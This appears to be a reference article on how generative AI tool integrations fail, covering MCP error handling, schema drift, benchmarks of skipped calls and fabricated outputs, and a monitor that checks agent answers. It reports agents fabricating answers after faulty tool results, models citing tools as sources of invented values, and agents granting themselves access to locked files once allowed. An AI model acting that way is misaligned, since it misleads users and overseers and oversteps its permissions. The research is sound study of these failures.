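# Tool and plugin integration failures in generative AI systems and their risk assessment

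## How generative models are connected to outside tools

A tool integration connects a generative AI model to outside software, so that the model's text output can trigger actions such as searching a database or issuing a refund. A *tool* is any outside software that a model can call to fetch information or carry out an action. A *plugin* is a packaged connection, often from a third party, that gives an AI application one or more tools. Separate teams, and often separate companies, build the parts, so an integration can fail even when each part seems sound to its makers. For example, a database may time out, and the model may then confidently answer a customer's question about an order it never looked up. Risk assessment means estimating how likely such an outcome is and how much harm it would do, and identifying which part needs fixing.

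Most of these systems are built around a language model, a program that takes in a sequence of text and computes a continuation of it piece by piece. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), published when the company first opened its chatbot to outside services, notes that such a program can only "emit text" on its own. The text may contain useful instructions, but another process has to follow them. *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that a model can describe an email but needs a tool to send one.

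The *host* is the application that runs the model, executes its tool calls and returns the results to it. The host usually runs the model by sending requests over the internet to the company that made it. A *tool call* is a structured request from the model that names a tool and its arguments. An *agent* is a model that a host runs in a loop, in which the model chooses tool calls and receives their results until a task ends.

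### One order lookup from start to finish

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant, and a customer types, "Where is my order A-1042?" The shop's engineers wrote the assistant, which is the host, and gave the model two tools, one that looks up orders and one that refunds them.

Before the model produces anything, the host places a description of each tool in its input. The machine-readable part of this description, covering the tool's name, its arguments and sometimes its results, is the *schema*. For the lookup tool it might read:

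```json
{
  "name": "get_order",
  "description": "Look up the status of one order.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id"]
  }
}
```

The model receives tool definitions as text. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, says that the company's service inserts them into the system message, the block of standing instructions that precedes the conversation. The definitions take up part of the limited input that the model can handle at once. OpenAI suggests, as a soft rule, offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, because accuracy is higher when the list is short.

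The customer's question calls for information that the model does not have, so the model outputs a tool call. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_01",
  "name": "get_order",
  "input": { "order_id": "A-1042" }
}
```

Nothing has happened in the order system yet. The host has to extract the tool's name and arguments, find the matching code and run it. That code queries the shop's order database, which returns a record. The host wraps the record in a result with the same identifier, `call_01`, so that the model's input shows which request the result answers. The result's content is a string, such as `{"status": "shipped", "expected": "2026-12-09"}`.

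Then the host sends the model a second request, which contains the customer's question, the tool call and the result. The model uses this input to answer that the order has shipped and should arrive on 9 December. The host displays the answer and the loop ends. If the model had also needed the parcel's location, it could have output another tool call, and the host would have repeated the process. In Anthropic's interface, the `stop_reason` field shows which case applies. The host keeps running tools while the value is `tool_use`. Any other value ends the loop, though not always with a finished answer, since the model may have reached a length limit or refused.

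A *component boundary* is a point where data or control passes between separately built parts. The lookup involves four of them.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Who usually controls each side |
|---|---|---|
| User and host | The question; the final answer | The customer; the shop |
| Host and model | Instructions, schemas, conversation and results; tool calls and answers | The shop; the model's provider |
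| Host and tool | Tool name and arguments; the result | The shop; the shop's own engineers or a plugin maker |
| Tool and the system behind it | A database query; a record | The tool's maker; another team, or another company such as a parcel carrier |

Even this simple exchange crosses boundaries ten times, because the host calls the model twice and every request needs a reply. The shop controls one side of the first three boundaries, but it may be unable to see anything that happens behind the tool.

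The table shows the common arrangement. Anthropic reports that the vast majority of its tool traffic goes to tools that run in the customer's own application. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the code itself. The model can then search, read the results and search again on Anthropic's machines before the shop's application receives a response and a record of what ran. Anthropic caps the number of rounds in this loop. If a response hits the cap, it comes back marked as paused, and the application must send it back for the work to continue.

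Wherever the code runs, the model receives only the tool's schema and the result, not the program that implements the tool. OpenAI notes that the result is typically a string in whatever format the developer likes, although it can also be images or files. If a live database and a week-old copy of it return the same string, the model cannot tell from its input which one the string came from. A model with access to a second source could cross-check the result, and a coding agent might be able to open the tool's source files, but a support assistant with two tools normally can do neither.

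OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes a model's tool calls conform to the schema, so a required `order_id` will be present and will be a string. The model can still supply the wrong order number, though. If it writes `A-1024` instead of `A-1042`, the call satisfies the schema but may refer to another customer's order. OpenAI therefore advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the host already knows. In its example, the customer has already picked an order from a menu, so ordinary code should pass the order number along.

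### From ChatGPT plugins to the Model Context Protocol

OpenAI launched ChatGPT plugins on 23 March 2023 with partners such as Expedia, Instacart and Slack. Each plugin came with a file describing its functions, and ChatGPT placed the documentation of enabled plugins in the model's prompt. Less than three months later, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced function calling, a more general mechanism available to all developers. Developers could describe their own functions in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the structure of data, and OpenAI had trained its models to reply with matching arguments. The same announcement acknowledged that hostile text in a tool's output could steer a model. Function calling remained after OpenAI withdrew plugins. ChatGPT users could start no new plugin conversations from 19 March 2024 and could continue old ones only until 9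 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. But function calling still required developers to write a separate connection for every data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) addressed this problem on 25 November 2024 with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A year later, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 10,000 active public MCP servers and announced that Anthropic was handing the standard to a fund it had set up under the Linux Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

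The Model Context Protocol project names each version after the date of its last incompatible change, and the current version as of December 2026 is 2026-07-28. The project had planned another release for December but moved the target to 30 March 2027, according to its roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles in MCP. The host is the AI application. A *server* is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the same machine as the host or on the internet. A *client* is a connector that the host creates to communicate with exactly one server. If the shop puts its order tools on one server and the parcel carrier runs another, the shop's assistant creates two clients.

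MCP adds two requests to the order lookup. The client first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with its tools and their schemas, which the host places in the model's input. When the model outputs its call to `get_order`, the client forwards it to the server as a `tools/call` request. The list of tools may change, so the schemas in the model's input may become out of date. A server that supports change notices should send one to any client that has subscribed to them.

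The full conversation stays with the host, and servers receive only the context they need. This protects the customer's privacy, since the carrier's server gets a tracking number and nothing about the complaint that prompted the question. However, the server can't detect when the tracking number belongs to the wrong order. The host has to check for this because only it has both the question and the arguments.

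The protocol also keeps no session between requests. A server that needs to keep track of something across calls, such as a shopping basket, should return an identifier when it creates the basket and accept that identifier in later calls. The model must then copy the identifier correctly each time. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, recommends that the server check on every call whether the caller may use the identifier and return a clear error if it has expired.

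### How MCP reports errors

MCP has two ways to report a failed tool call. A *protocol error* means that the request itself is faulty or the server has broken down. If the model outputs a call to `find_order` and no such tool exists, the server replies with an error code and the message "Unknown tool". A *tool error* ("tool execution error" in the specification) means that the request reached a real tool but the tool could not do its job, for example because the order service was offline or the order number had the wrong format. The server then returns an ordinary result with the flag `isError` set to true and a text describing the problem.

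The flag is meant to help the model recover from errors. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients should pass tool errors to the model, because a message such as "order numbers have one letter and four digits" gives it enough information to correct the call and try again. For the same reason, Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal the maintainers have since accepted, reclassified invalid arguments from protocol errors to tool errors. Clients may also pass on protocol errors, though the specification describes recovery from these as less likely. However, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the documentation for the project's own TypeScript toolkit, describes a protocol error as one "the model never sees". Calling a nonexistent tool is a protocol error, so whether the model receives that error depends on how the host is built.

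A tool error arrives inside a response that the protocol treats as successful, so monitoring software that counts only protocol errors will log the failed lookup as a success. The flag that marks a tool error also depends on how the tool's code handles exceptions. The TypeScript toolkit turns any exception that escapes from that code into a tool error. But if a programmer catches the exception inside the tool and returns an empty list of orders, the server sends the list without the flag, and it looks like the record of a customer who has never bought anything.

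Neither channel covers a well-formed result that is wrong. If a tool publishes an output schema, the server must return structured data that fits it, and the client should check that it does. This check will catch a missing `status` field but not an outdated status.

### Faults, failures and side effects

A *fault* is a defect or abnormal condition in a component. In the order lookup, the database might take 40 seconds to reply when the host waits only 30, or the tool might cut off the last lines of a long record. The model can also be faulty, for instance when it swaps two digits of the order number.

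A *failure* occurs when the whole system does not do what it should, whether or not anyone notices. If the database times out and the assistant tells the customer that order A-1042 does not exist, the timeout is the fault and the false answer is the failure. Many faults do not cause failures. The host may retry after the timeout and receive the record, so the customer sees only a short delay. When a failure does occur, the person who encounters it can seldom repair the fault. In this example, the customer reads the false answer, but the database belongs to a team that has never seen the assistant's conversations.

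A *silent failure* produces no signal, such as an error flag or an on-screen apology, that a person or program can act on. Suppose the lookup tool reads from a copy of the order database that stopped updating on Monday. On Thursday the tool returns `"status": "processing"` in valid JSON, with `isError` set to false. The model writes that the order has not shipped, which is correct given its input, but the parcel has already been delivered. The only component that failed is the job that copies the database, which runs outside the exchange.

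The harm from a failure depends heavily on whether the tool call had a *side effect*, meaning a lasting change in the world, such as a payment, message or deletion. Looking up an order has almost none, so a host can repeat the lookup freely. The shop's other tool issues refunds. If the assistant acts on the stale record and refunds an order that has already arrived, a later correct answer will not bring the money back. If the host repeats a refund because the first confirmation was lost, the shop may pay twice.

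## Where a single tool call can go wrong

A single tool call can fail because the software around the model is faulty or because the model misuses working software. Engineers can repair a software fault, such as a server that will not start. But the shop's engineers usually cannot retrain a model that looks up the wrong order, so they have to prevent or contain such mistakes in the host.

### Faults in the connecting software

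Bug reports give the most detailed picture of the software faults. For *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) collected reports about MCP servers from GitHub, a website where developers publish and maintain software. They searched for code that uses MCP's Python toolkit and found 13,555 projects. Removing little-used projects and those with no issue closed since MCP's launch left 470. They checked these by hand and removed tutorials, projects in other languages and projects that used MCP only for testing, which left 279.

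The 279 projects had 9,742 closed issues, a mixture of bug reports, questions and requests. The researchers dropped those not in English, used a language model to pick out the bug reports, and discarded reports that were stale, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. A clustering program sorted the remaining 3,282 bug reports into 101 groups by topic. Most groups dealt with matters such as user interfaces and databases, but nine dealt with MCP itself. Those nine groups and a keyword search of the rest yielded 407 issues, which two of the researchers labelled by hand. They set aside 24 whose cause or authenticity they could not establish. Because some issues described more than one fault, they assigned 419 labels in all.

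| Category | Labels | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server/tool configuration: how a server defines, runs and connects its tools | 133 | 31.74% | A server sent 1,536 numbers with every fact, which swelled its results from about 5,000 tokens (pieces of text) to more than 250,000 |
| Server/host configuration: how a host launches and communicates with a server | 120 | 28.64% | Claude Desktop could not start a Wikipedia server because it did not search the folder that held the program |
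| Server setting: the environment in which a server runs | 115 | 27.45% | A ready-made server package crashed at startup because it lacked a required library |
| Documentation | 29 | 6.92% | A sample configuration had `REDIS_PSW` where the server needed `REDIS_PWD`, so logins failed |
| General programming | 22 | 5.25% | Misplaced quotation marks in the code crashed a server at startup |

The three configuration and setting categories account for 88% of the labels. Most of these faults arise from how separately built parts fit together, and ordinary coding errors are comparatively rare. The researchers classified each fault by where someone introduced it or would mainly fix it. A missing library can therefore appear in any of the three large categories, depending on whether it stops the server, disables one tool or prevents the host from launching the server.

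Most of the examples in the table are obvious failures, such as a crash or a failed login, but Taraghi and colleagues also found silent ones. They gave five labels to tools that logged an operation as successful although it had not had the intended effect. Only 17 labels, about 4%, concerned the language model. In one of these cases, a model controlling a smart home "corrected" a device's identifier after one successful command, and its later calls named a device that did not exist. The 4% figure is weak evidence of how often models err, because the researchers set out to study faults in server code and took their reports from server projects.

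The researchers then surveyed people who build MCP servers and received 41 valid responses. The survey left out general programming errors, which are not specific to MCP. Every other type of fault had been encountered by at least some respondents. The most common was trouble handling a tool's response, for example because the result was too large or had the wrong format. Two-thirds of those who answered had encountered it, yet it accounts for only 18 of the 419 labels. One likely reason is that people report a server that fails to start more often than an oversized result, which may only make the answer slow or poor. Respondents gave the highest severity rating to mismatches between host and server, such as a host that tries to connect by a method the server does not support.

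These numbers have limits that matter for risk assessment. The percentages are shares of reported bugs, and the study did not count successful tool calls, so 31.74% is not the chance that a call will fail. The sample covers popular open-source servers in Python and leaves out private servers and faults in MCP's own toolkits. The language model that picked out the bug reports scored 0.77 out of 1 on a test set of just 40 issues. Only 41 people responded to the survey, although the researchers had gathered 10,756 email addresses for their invitations. The survey took place within a year of MCP's launch, and the protocol has changed since.

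### How a tested connection breaks later

Many of these faults are present from the start, and a test would find them. Others appear after a connection has passed all its tests, because one component changes and the other does not.

*Schema drift* is a change in a tool's schema after engineers have built and tested a host against it. Suppose the parcel carrier renames the required argument `tracking_number` to `shipment_id`. If the shop's own code supplies the old name, the carrier's server will reject every call. If the model supplies the name, the host may recover by itself once it fetches the new schema, unless an old example in the shop's instructions leads the model to use the old name.

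Such changes are common in some widely used servers. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, examined 604 releases of 39 MCP servers from January 2025 to September 2026. They counted 1,197 cases in which a tool's input schema changed from one release to the next, and found only 580 in which every old call remained valid. Popular third-party servers accounted for 1,110 of the changes, and the MCP project's official servers for the other 87. The sample was not random, so the counts do not show how common such changes are overall.

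A change that leaves old calls valid can still be dangerous. Desktop Commander, a server that lets a model run commands on a computer, added a `shell` argument in version 0.1.35 that accepts any text and selects the program that interprets the command. Old calls still worked, but a safety rule written for one interpreter no longer covered everything the model could run. Ameur and colleagues found that in at least 76 of the 580 compatible changes, a new or wider argument affected what a tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. They also checked whether eight MCP products ask the user to approve a tool again after its input schema widens. They could determine the behaviour of six, and none of those six asks for approval again.

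Changes to the host can also break tools. In one of the bug reports that Taraghi and colleagues collected, a host update made all of a server's tools fail at once. The schemas had not changed, but the updated host no longer supported one of the constructions in them.

Even when all the software is up to date, the model may not adapt to a redesigned tool. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers merged several tools into one, models often went on calling the original names. Many of these models had picked the right action but expressed it in the wrong form. When the researchers executed the invalid calls as the actions they evidently stood for, success rose by 69 percentage points for one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and by 15 for another, Qwen2.5-14B. To ease the transition, *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) recommends that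 server makers give any breaking change a new major version number and keep the old schema working for a period.

Expired credentials break a connection without any change to the code. A *credential* is a password, key or token that proves to a service who is calling. If the carrier issues the shop a token that lasts 90 days, a connection that passed its tests on the first day will fail on every call from day 91. A valid credential may also lack a permission that the call needs. In one reported case, a search of a company knowledge base failed because the tool re-ranked its results by default and the account had no permission to do that. Taraghi and colleagues' respondents rated authentication as the hardest type of fault to fix, and 35% of those who rated it said that fixing it took high effort. The shop can record each token's expiry date and renew the token early, but regular test calls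 with the live credential will also catch a token that the carrier has cancelled.

A *default* is the value a tool uses when a call leaves an argument out, and changing one can reverse the meaning of a call. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gives an example from GitHub's own MCP server. If a request to create a repository gives only a name, version 1.3.0 makes the repository public, while version 1.4.0 makes it private. A repository meant to be private can therefore become public when a model writes the call from the newer schema and an older copy of the server executes it. This can happen during a gradual update or after an update is reversed. Kim and Kang ran two copies of each version behind a program that distributed requests among them at random. Whenever a call based on the new schema reached an old copy, that copy requested a public repository. They recorded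 the requests locally, so no real repository was exposed.

Human approval does not prevent this problem if the tool changes after the model has written the call. In another of their experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote calls that relied on a default recipient. While the calls waited for permission, the researchers changed the default, and all 12 delayed calls went to the new recipient. The simple remedy is to state important arguments in full. When the GitHub call included `private: true`, both versions treated it as private.

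### What validation, pinning and contract tests catch

*Schema validation* checks a tool call against the tool's schema before the tool runs. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) sets out three checks: the tool exists, the argument names match the schema and all required arguments are present, and each value has the right type. A validator can also enforce a list of allowed values, such as `standard` and `express` for a delivery method. Schema validation stops malformed calls with little computation.

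A tool call can pass validation and still be useless for the task. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, gave a model the same tools in three forms: plain prose, JSON Schema, and JSON Schema with detailed error messages. The schemas reduced malformed calls but not valid calls that were useless for the task. This was a small pilot with a single model of half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model completed no task in any condition, so the results cannot show whether reducing malformed calls helps a model complete more tasks.

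*Version pinning* means fixing the exact release of a server, or of a library it needs, so that engineers decide when to update. If the shop runs the server itself, pinning keeps out renamed arguments and altered defaults until someone has tested them. It cannot prevent changes to a service that another company hosts. Pinning also preserves old defects. Kim and Kang found that version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database server, changed data even in read-only mode, whereas version 0.22.6 refused the same call.

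A host can also pin a tool's definition by storing a fingerprint of it and asking a person to approve any change. For the releases Ameur and colleagues studied, this would have meant 2,004 approval requests, 807 for changes to a title or description alone. Pinning only the input schema would have meant 1,197. Their own rule, which requires approval when a change may let a call do something it could not do before, needed 645. Even 645 requests may lead people to approve changes without reading them. No rule of this kind detects a change in a tool's behaviour when its schema stays the same.

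A *contract test* sends a tool a known call and checks the response against what the two sides have agreed. For `get_order`, the shop could keep a dummy order in the database and check every hour that the tool reports it as shipped. Some testing programs generate such calls from the schema. The MCP project also has a conformance framework, which *MCPGuard* (2026) describes as running clients and servers through set scenarios and checking their observable behaviour. Conformance concerns the protocol, so a server can follow MCP correctly and still return out-of-date data.

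A contract test catches only the faults it was written to check for. For example, a test that always includes `private: true` cannot detect a change in the default. The test must also resemble real use. Taraghi and colleagues recommend launching the server the way the host does, because many faults come from the host's own paths and settings. They also recommend testing how the server handles empty, oversized, partial and malformed data from the systems behind it.

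| Problem | Schema validation | Version pinning | Contract test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model leaves out a required argument | Catches it | No help | No help |
| A new release renames an argument | Rejects calls with the old name, if the host has the new schema | Prevents it, if the shop runs the server | Catches it |
| A credential expires | No help | No help | Catches it, if the test runs regularly with the live credential |
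| A default changes behind the same schema | No help | Prevents it, if the shop runs the server | Catches it, if the test omits the argument and checks the outcome |
| The model supplies a valid but wrong value | No help | No help | No help |

A contract test uses calls an engineer wrote in advance, so it cannot check the call a model writes for a particular customer. *ToolContractGate* (2026) proposes checking every live request against an approved, versioned contract instead. This check can stop a request that refers to the contract for creating a support ticket but names the tool for closing one. The check cannot determine which ticket the customer meant.

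### Mistakes the model makes with a working tool

A model can choose the wrong tool, supply wrong arguments, skip a necessary call, make an unnecessary one, ignore the result or invent output. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers from 2023 to 2026, covering 19 benchmarks, and grouped more than sixty named types of error into six clusters. One cluster covers such mistakes in individual tool calls. The others cover planning, long tasks, teams of agents, safety, and flaws in the benchmarks.

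Their review finds that leading models have become good at choosing a tool and filling in its arguments within a single exchange. They do worse when a task takes several turns, when they must keep track of earlier changes, or when they must decide whether to call a tool at all. This narrative review groups the errors by judgement and does not rerun any of the experiments, so it is better evidence of which problems recur than of how often.

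A model can choose the wrong tool by calling one that does not exist, and the host or server can reject that call. But if the model calls the refund tool for a customer who only wants to know where a parcel is, the call would pass every format check. Failure rates generally rise with the number and variety of tools available, according to Albayaydh and colleagues. The shop can therefore give its tools clearly different descriptions and withhold the refund tool until the customer asks for a refund.

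Wrong arguments are harder to detect. NoisyToolBench, one benchmark in the review, tested requests that lacked necessary information, and models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for it. Marking the argument as required in the schema does not prevent this, because a made-up value satisfies the requirement.

An argument can be valid in every respect that software can easily check and still be wrong. Suppose order A-1042 contains a teapot for €40 and a mug for €20. The customer writes that the mug arrived broken, and the model calls the refund tool with these arguments:

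```json
{ "order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 60 }
```

The order number is correct and belongs to this customer. The amount is a number, as the schema requires, and it does not exceed the order total. But the shop has refunded a teapot the customer did not complain about. Checking the call against the schema cannot catch this error, because only the customer's message reveals it. A better design would replace `amount` with an item identifier and let ordinary code look up the price. The model could still pick the teapot, so the host should also show the customer the item and the sum before issuing the refund.

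### Skipped calls, ignored results and invented output

The other four mistakes concern whether the model calls a tool and what it does with the tool's output. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured them separately, using 1,000 tasks split equally among finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The model needs a tool for 750 of the tasks. For the other 250, the same tools are available, but the model should answer directly.

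In each of the 750 tasks, a mock tool returns a value that differs from the one a model might have learned in training. For example, the tool might return a share price of $240 when the model has probably learned a price of about $190. An answer of $240 shows that the model used the tool's result, while $190 suggests that it did not.

In the test, the model first receives the question and the tools, and decides whether to make a call. If the call is valid, the test program runs the mock tool, returns the result and asks for a final answer with no further calls allowed. A set of fixed rules and two other language models then each label the exchange, and the majority label is used. *Clean tool use* means that the model called the expected tool and used its result without adding invented details.

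Soni reports results for 19 models. The best, Grok-4.3, achieved clean tool use in 86.33% of the tasks that needed a tool, and the average was 75.02%. The next two models scored 84.11% and 82.68%, close enough that Soni treats the top models as a group rather than ranking them. The table shows six of the 19.

| Model | Clean use | Skipped call | Ignored result | Invented output | Unnecessary call |
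|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33% | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.13% | 0.81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28% | 15.64% | 4.41% | 0.67% | 0.00% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.14% | 14.17% | 5.48% | 1.20% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.00% | 18.57% | 2.02% | 0.40% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58% | 24.23% | 11.17% | 2.02% | 77.73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32% | 20.64% | 30.43% | 1.61% | 98.39% |

The first four percentages in each row are shares of the 750 tasks that needed a tool, and the last is a share of the 250 that did not.

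In the tasks that needed a tool, skipping the call was the most common failure for 18 of the 19 models. This fits the review's finding that models have particular trouble deciding whether to call a tool. If the shop's assistant skips a call, it answers a question about an order it never looked up. The shop can have ordinary code fetch the record whenever a message contains an order number, so that the lookup doesn't depend on the model's decision.

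Once a model had called the tool, it usually used the result. Seventeen models ignored the result in fewer than 6% of tasks, though the two Llama models ignored it far more often. The rate may also depend on the subject. Under the fixed rules alone, which sometimes count a correct paraphrase as an error, the median rate among those 17 models was 12.24% for finance tasks and 0.68% for cybersecurity tasks. Soni suggests that remembered share prices and similar figures may compete with the tool's values, but does not claim that finance is harder in itself. A host can guard against ignored results by taking critical values, such as a delivery date, directly from the record and displaying them beside the model's text.

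A *fabrication* is a specific wrong or unsupported answer that the model presents as fact. ToolFailBench uses the word more narrowly, for invented structured details that a model adds after a real call, such as a date the tool never returned. This was rare, at no more than 2.42% for any model. If a model skips the lookup and makes up a delivery date, it has also fabricated an answer, but the benchmark counts this as a skipped call. Soni left two further models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, out of the main results because they made no clean tool calls in the tasks that needed them. In several cases they still named a tool as the source of plausible values. A customer who read such an answer would think the assistant had checked. The host can expose this because it has a record of every call it executed. However, the test program may have failed to recognise some of mistral-7b's calls, so that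 model's missing calls may be partly a software fault.

The 86.33% score does not predict how a model will perform in a working product. Each task is a single question with a mock tool that always works, so the benchmark does not cover long conversations or what models do after a tool has failed. It has no separate label for wrong arguments. Its traps also count a model as failing if it rejects a surprising value and answers from memory, although rejecting the value would be right if the tool were returning stale data. Stronger models released since the test may do better. The pattern of failures is more informative than the top score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen2.5-72B all achieved about 79% clean use, but GPT-5.4 Mini ignored results more than twice as often as Qwen2.5-72B, which skipped more calls.

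The models differed most in how often they made unnecessary calls. Seventeen of the 19 made them in fewer than 2% of the tasks that needed no tool. Llama-3.1-70B made them in 77.73% of those tasks, while Qwen2.5-72B, a model of similar size, made none. Soni concludes that size alone does not explain the difference and that the model family and its training probably matter. An unneeded order lookup wastes a little time and money, but an unneeded refund has a side effect, so the shop should require a person's confirmation before the refund tool runs, however rarely its chosen model makes unnecessary calls in tests.

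## How models respond when a tool fails

Every tool in ToolFailBench worked, but real tools can time out, refuse access or return incomplete data. A model's response depends heavily on whether the fault shows in the text it receives. An explicit error such as "permission denied" gives the model no data to answer from and an obvious reason to try another approach, but an incomplete result may look exactly like a complete one.

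*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes an agent that had to total the revenue in a set of records. The tool returned only half of the rows, with no error or other sign that any were missing. The agent added those rows correctly and reported total revenue of 32,000, about a third below the correct total of 48,750. If the tool had refused access instead, the agent would have had to find the data elsewhere, report that it could not, or make up a number.

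The 32,000 figure counts as a fabrication even though the model did not invent it. A reader would have no reason to doubt the number.

### What RetryRealistic tested

To measure how often this happens, Kaynar and colleagues built RetryRealistic, a testbed for *fault injection*, the practice of deliberately causing faults to see how a system responds. Its agents work with real files and databases and have eight tools. Four tools read, write, list and check for files. The others run commands, query a database, fetch data from a local web server and do arithmetic. Some faults are genuine. For example, the researchers withdrew permission to read a file before a run, so the operating system refused access. For others, a program between the agent and its tools altered the result or replaced it with an error.

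The researchers wrote 30 tasks, each with a known answer and an alternative way to reach it. The tasks need a minimum of two to seven tool calls. Four models each attempted every task three times under each fault that applied to it, with a limit of 20 steps, which produced 2,100 faulted runs. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the four, compared each final answer with the known answer and labelled it correct, fabricated or an *honest failure*, meaning that the agent reported the data as unavailable or gave no result.

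This grading was fairly reliable. When two other models graded a sample of 216 runs, they agreed on 94% of them. The same two models agreed on only 67% when they classified the agent's behaviour, for example as a retry loop or a drift away from the task.

| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Share of specific answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 58% |
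| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 23% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 28% |

The last column shows the share of all specific answers, right or wrong, that were fabricated. This approximates the risk to someone who has received an answer after a fault. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but was about three times as likely to be wrong when it gave a specific answer.

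The type of fault also made a large difference.

| Fault | If the agent repeats the call | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | Incomplete again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Fails again | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
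| Login required | Fails again | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Command ends in an error | Fails again | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Item not found | Fails again | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Agents fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs with partial results, compared with 15.3% after a denied permission. Every model fabricated most often when results were partial, including DeepSeek-V4, which did so in 27.2% of those runs. The rate for data that really are incomplete is probably higher than 38.3%, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the tool had returned a single row or something else that the program could not cut, so the result stayed intact.

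A denied permission is safer mainly because agents usually report it. When they answered anyway, they were wrong more often than right. Correct answers were rare partly because the test stopped agents from changing a file's permissions. After the researchers lifted that block, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers after a denied permission rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. Outside a test, an agent that grants itself access to a locked file may do more harm than one that gives no answer.

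Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault affects the outcome more than the choice of model does. They calculate that the type of fault explains 6.1% of the variation in whether a run ended in fabrication, and the choice of model explains 3.8%. These figures support their conclusion for the four models tested, but both are small, so most of the variation must come from other things, such as the task and chance.

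### Silent ingestion

Partial results and denied permissions differ in more than their content. For example, they affect different calls, and some tasks are harder than others. A further test on 27 tasks therefore varied only what the tool returned, keeping the tool, the moment of the fault and its persistence the same. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after a valid but empty one, and 16.0% after a message that the data were unavailable. They were also correct more often after that message (60.5%) than after partial data (42.0%), probably because the message led them to use the alternative source.

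How much a clear error message helped depended on the model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 25% of runs with partial data and in none after a clear error message. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 37% and 33%.

In the mechanism Kaynar and colleagues call *silent ingestion*, the agent accepts faulty data as valid on first contact, without retrying or flagging a problem, and builds its answer on them. They contrast this with another explanation, in which an agent repeatedly retries a failing call, fills its input with confusing messages and finally makes something up. That explanation does not fit the results, because under persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated answers in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried once or never. However, a partial result never fails visibly, so all runs with partial results fall into the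 low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate.

The researchers therefore also counted how often agents repeated a call that had returned partial or malformed data. In 554 of 609 runs (91%) they repeated it at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The 91% is best read as an upper limit on silent ingestion, because it can include runs in which the agent spotted the problem and turned to another source, or in which the fault left the data unchanged. The test also does not show that repeating the call would have helped, since the tool would have returned incomplete data again.

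For the shop's assistant, the equivalent would be an order search that returns only 20 of a customer's 35 orders, after which the model says that the customer never bought a mug. The shop can reduce this risk by having the tool also return the total number of matching orders. Ordinary code in the host can then compare that total with the number of orders returned and treat a mismatch as an error.

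### A monitor that checks the agent's work

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a remedy, in which a second model and some ordinary code monitor the agent. It works in five steps.

1. **Supervision during the run.** Once an error has appeared, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews the record after every step, along with simple counts such as the number of identical retries. It can add a correction to the agent's next input up to five times per run.
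2. **Recalculation.** When the agent proposes a final answer that is a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects the answer if the two differ.
3. **Grounding.** Code picks out the main values in the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool's output.
4. **Restatement.** If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result and then checks again.
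5. **Relevance.** For the remaining answers, the second model judges whether the agent has answered a different question from the one it received.

A rejected answer goes back to the agent with an explanation, and the agent may revise it once, which limits the damage from mistaken rejections. The emphasis on code came from a failed first attempt in which a model judged whether an answer was fabricated. That model rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

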